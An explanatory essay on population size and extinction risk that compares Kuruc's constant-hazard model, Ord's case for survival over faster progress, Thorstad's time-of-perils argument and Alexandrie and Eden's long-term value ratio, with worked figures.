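Another contributor observes that human survival matters less if a non-human civilisation would use the same resources about as well. If such a civilisation eventually arose on Earth and the ageing Sun ended it on a fixed date, it could gain the 800 years that the larger human population loses by going extinct earlier.

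## What follows for work on reducing extinction risk?

Anyone who wants humanity to live more good lives can try to increase the population or try to make extinction less likely. The constant-hazard model lets us compare the two. Dividing the top and bottom of N/(x + hN) by N gives:

expected total lives = 1 / (x/N + h)

The endogenous hazard, h, is already a risk per person-year. The exogenous hazard, x, is a risk per year, so dividing it by N, the number of people alive that year, gives a risk per person-year too. A larger population lowers x/N but doesn't change h, so in this model adding people helps only by spreading exogenous risk over more people. Doubling the population adds as many lives as halving the yearly chance of an asteroid strike.

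### Changes of one percent

Suppose that people could make any one of the small changes below, and that it lasted forever. The figures follow from the model but are not in Kuruc's papers.

| Lasting change | Gain in expected total lives | If the exogenous share is 0.4% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1% larger | p_exo × 1% | 0.004% | 0.5% |
| Exogenous hazard 1% lower | p_exo × 1% | 0.004% | 0.5% |
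| Endogenous hazard 1% lower | (1 − p_exo) × 1% | 0.996% | 0.5% |

At an exogenous share of 50 percent, all three changes are equally good. At 0.4 percent, the superforecasters' figure for this century, lowering the endogenous hazard does 249 times as much good as either of the other two.

With eight billion people, an h of one in ten trillion and an exogenous share of 0.4 percent, history lasts about 1,245 years on average. One percent more people means 80 million more at every date, and over 1,245 years they would live about 100 billion person-years. But they also bring extinction closer, which removes almost as many person-years, so the net gain is only about 400 million person-years. Lowering h by 1 percent instead adds about 100 billion person-years, because the existing population lasts longer.

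These figures assume that research returns (λ) equal 1. If λ is 0.75, so ideas increase more slowly than population, a 1 percent larger population adds about 0.25 percent to total lives. Lowering the endogenous hazard is then only about four times as good as enlarging the population.

Safer technology also makes additional people more valuable. If people cut h by nine-tenths, the exogenous share would rise from 0.4 to 3.9 percent, and an extra person-year would add nearly ten times as much. Protection against asteroids makes additional people less valuable, because it removes the risk that a larger population would have diluted.

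Kuruc doesn't estimate the cost of increasing the population or of lowering the endogenous hazard, so we can't tell from the table where money would do the most good. If the population were one percent larger, the additional people would need homes and schools, but they would also work and pay taxes. Lowering the endogenous hazard permanently means making every future technology slightly less dangerous, including those nobody has imagined. At an exogenous share of 0.4 percent, increasing the population is the better use of money only if a one percent increase costs less than 1/249 as much as a one percent cut in the endogenous hazard.

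### A year of progress or a better chance of survival

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord compares a burst of progress with a single improvement in humanity's chance of surviving the dangers of the near future. Raising that chance from 80 to 81 percent increases the expected value of everything that comes later by one-eightieth, or 1.25 percent. A burst of progress is worth much less because, even with a fixed end date, it only replaces a short period now with an equally short one at the end.

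Suppose that humanity will spend most of its future at a level of value far above today's. A burst of progress is then better only if:

time gained / length of the future > proportional rise in the chance of survival

A typical species lasts about a million years. Over a future of that length, advancing progress by one year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. The comparison also assumes a fixed end date, which is the assumption most favourable to advancing progress.

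We can put population increases on the same scale, though Ord does not. If the population is 1 percent larger for a century and then returns to its old path, the extra 80 million people add eight billion person-years. That is one year for a world of eight billion, or a millionth of a million-year future. If the population stays 1 percent larger forever and extinction is exogenous, total lives rise by 1 percent, as much as raising the chance of survival from 80 to 80.8 percent would add. Whether the increase lasts therefore matters far more than its size in any one century.

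Ord warns that many changes look permanent but only bring forward something that would have happened anyway. Preventing extinction avoids this problem because nobody can reverse extinction later. A baby boom may have this problem if the population would have settled at the same size without one.

### Some kinds of progress over others

Ord concludes that work on progress could compete with work on survival only if it advanced some kinds of progress more than others. Defensive technology and better collective decisions could lower the risk of extinction. Moral progress could improve humanity's values before they become hard to change. The value of these effects can grow with the length of the future, so they could matter more than the years gained by faster progress.

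In the essay for Forethought, Ord says this idea has "uncomfortable consequences". If faster progress of every kind would be harmful overall, but faster progress of some kinds would be good, then faster progress of the remaining kinds must be even more harmful. That might be a reason to favour moral and institutional progress and even to delay some science, technology and economic growth. Ord argues that supporters of faster progress have yet to show that it isn't harmful overall, but he does not claim that it is.

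Increasing the population is a poor way to reduce extinction risk. Kuruc's model has a single level of technology, so adding people advances all technology together. Moving researchers from dangerous fields to protective ones could lower h without adding people.

But it is sometimes hard to tell which fields are protective. For example, the philosopher David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it. Ord and others who worry about extinction therefore oppose research on deflection.

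### When the danger returns every century

Thorstad's main argument concerns how much it is worth to reduce risk for a limited time. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

v × (1 − r) / r

This is four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent.

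Now suppose people remove only this century's risk. If the risk is 20 percent a century, surviving this century gives people an expected five centuries, including this one. Removing the risk raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, so it adds 20 percent of five centuries, or one century. If the risk is 2 percent a century, survival gives an expected 50 centuries, and 2 percent of 50 is again one. When the risk is higher, removing it raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future is shorter. These two effects cancel, so halving this century's risk adds half a century, whatever the risk was.

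A century of life for eight billion people is 800 billion person-years. That is a lot, but a century is tiny compared with the millions of years that people often cite when they argue for preventing extinction. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its level would add less than one person-year, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

Two changes to the model raise the value of reducing extinction risk, though a high risk still limits it. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the square of the number of centuries counted from the present one, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20 percent, and nearly 50,000 times as much when the risk is 0.2 percent. If value stays constant but the 10 percent cut applies to every future century as well, the cut is worth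 only five-ninths as much as the present century when the risk is 20 percent.

The same kind of recurring danger makes population size neutral in Kuruc's model, but making a century safer can still add far more person-years than adding people. With eight billion people, h at one in ten trillion and an exogenous share of 0.4 percent, removing all technological risk for a century adds almost 800 billion person-years, while doubling the population for that century adds about 3 billion. The difference arises because removing the risk postpones extinction, whereas a larger population brings it sooner.

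### If the danger ends

Thorstad accepts that reducing risk could be enormously valuable if humanity is passing through what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by a safe one. The table gives his figures for a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries of value. He assumes a risk of 20 percent a century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
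|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The risk in the bottom row is close to the upper limit on natural risk that the survival of our genus suggests, so reaching it would mean removing nearly all technological risk. The danger also has to end soon, because people who face a 20 percent risk of extinction in each of 50 centuries will almost certainly die out, even if they eliminate the risk in the first century.

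Thorstad doubts that a short dangerous period is likely. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser and more united, but a country with a twentieth of the world's population already bears a twentieth of the loss from extinction. Uniting it with the rest of the world would therefore make survival at most 20 times as important to its government, and risk would have to fall by a much larger factor. Settlements on Mars would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but probably not from an engineered disease or a hostile superintelligence. Settlements around distant stars might offer more protection, but would take many millennia.

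Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger, for instance by managing other risks. This leaves a large gap in the argument, because powerful AI is one of the few things that could plausibly change the level of risk within a century or two.

A safe period can also dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01 percent a century. Otherwise, the risk stays at 20 percent forever. The 10 percent cut is then worth about eight centuries, 80 times as much as if the danger were certain to continue. The safe future contributes more than the dangerous one as long as its probability is above about one in 1,600. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt any particular story about how the danger will end, but we would need much stronger reasons to put the probability that low.

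A larger population also becomes valuable again if the future is safe from everything except natural risks. In the same illustration, a permanent 1 percent increase in population would add almost 1 percent to total lives. Cutting this century's risk by 1 percent would raise the chance of surviving it from 80 to 80.2 percent, which would add only 0.25 percent to total lives. But the population increase would have to last for about a million years, while the safety measure would have to work only once.

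### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The usual case for giving priority to preventing extinction goes back to Derek Parfit, who compared a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit argued that the last 1 percent matters most because its survival allows all later generations to exist. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that this argument assumes the population would recover. Their paper became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025.

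They measure how lasting a loss is with what they call the long-term value ratio:

share of all present and future lives lost / share of people alive now who die

Extinction has a ratio of 1, because both shares are 100 percent. If a catastrophe kills half of humanity but the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to zero. Alexandrie and Eden use the ratio to compare the value of spending a little more on each danger. They assume that governments care only about people alive now and already divide their safety budgets so that the last dollar does equally well against every danger. This is a strong assumption, since governments may neglect some dangers.

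Whether the population recovers from a catastrophe depends on what determines how many children people have. In Thomas Malthus's model, natural resources limit the population. After a catastrophe, each survivor has more land, so people become richer and have more children until the population returns to its old limit. But richer people today generally have fewer children. If social norms determine family size, people keep having as many children as before, and a population that falls by half stays at half of what it would have been.

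In the standard economic model of family size, by Gary Becker and Robert Barro, a catastrophe has opposing effects on how many children people have. Survivors are richer, so they can afford more children, but their time is also worth more, so raising children costs them more in lost wages. With the parameter values Alexandrie and Eden chose, the population partly recovers if a catastrophe kills less than about 13 percent of people. If it kills more but humanity survives, the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the initial one. Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on the exact figures.

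A more robust result concerns catastrophes that destroy people and property in equal proportion. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, buildings and other capital. Each survivor then has as much capital as before, so wages and wealth per person don't change. The economic reasons for having children don't change either, so the population stays 50 percent smaller. Preventing such a war has a ratio of 1, the same as preventing extinction.

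*Population After a Catastrophe*, a report from the research group CEARCH, also finds that the population would probably not return to its current level, mainly because people would still prefer small families. It adds that a lower peak would leave humanity less time to find a way out of permanent decline.

### Does half the population mean half the future?

Alexandrie and Eden set aside population's effect on technology, which Kuruc studies. If a lethal invention causes extinction, the smaller population may lose nothing in the long run. In the constant-hazard model, the ratio for the nuclear war they consider therefore depends on the exogenous share. The figures below are not in their paper.

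| Exogenous share | Total lives lost if the population halves forever | Long-term value ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.18 |
| 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.008 |

If the exogenous share is low, extinction is again far worse than other catastrophes. The war would still kill four billion people, which is reason enough to prevent it, but it would only slightly change how many people live in the rest of history.

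The same question affects an estimate that Alexandrie and Eden offer as an illustration. Bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000. Giving each person saved an average share of the world's capital would cost another $40,000, so $100 permanently adds about 0.0022 people to the population. Using the estimate of 10^24 future lives by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, Alexandrie and Eden calculate that $100 would add 275 billion lives. That is over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for spending $100 on pandemic protection. Alexandrie and Eden caution against taking the figure literally, partly because the Barro–Becker model would have to hold indefinitely.

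A future of 10^24 lives also requires a good chance that humanity escapes recurring danger from technology. If h stays at one in ten trillion, humanity can expect to live at most 10 trillion person-years. With an exogenous share of 0.4 percent, permanently adding one person to the population adds about 5 person-years, so $100 buys about four days of life. The estimate for pandemic protection would shrink too, because it assumes an equally large future.

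The objection to giving extinction special priority is therefore strongest if humanity is likely to become safe from its own inventions. In that case, permanently losing half the population would reduce the number of future lives by nearly half.

### Policies on birth rates

Kuruc's neutrality result is not a case for smaller populations. Under the same assumptions, having fewer people adds no lives either, and it means fewer lives if there is any chance of exogenous extinction. In *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, Kuruc (2026) argues that the environmental gains from a shrinking population are far smaller than most people believe, and that complacency about the decline may do harm.

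The result weakens a common argument for raising birth rates, that more people would produce more ideas and so make everyone richer. It also limits how many person-years a temporary rise in births can add over the whole of history. A policy that leads to one more person living for 80 years adds 40 person-years if the exogenous share is 50 percent, but only about four months if it is 0.4 percent.

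These figures assume that the population will eventually stop shrinking without the policy. If it won't, birth rates matter much more. Suppose a population of eight billion shrinks by 1 percent a year forever, h is one in ten trillion, and there is no exogenous danger. Starting with 1 percent more people adds 0.96 percent to expected total lives, while lowering h by 1 percent adds only 0.04 percent, because the population will probably die out before anyone makes the lethal invention. Slowing the decline to 0.99 percent a year also adds about 0.96 percent. The case for a birth-rate policy on these grounds depends mostly on whether it would help end a decline that would otherwise continue.

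Governments also have more immediate reasons to care about birth rates. In the November 2024 paper, Kuruc lists pensions, education, new businesses and pressure on the environment among the things that may depend on the size or age of the population. A country with few workers for each pensioner has a problem within decades, regardless of what eventually causes human extinction.
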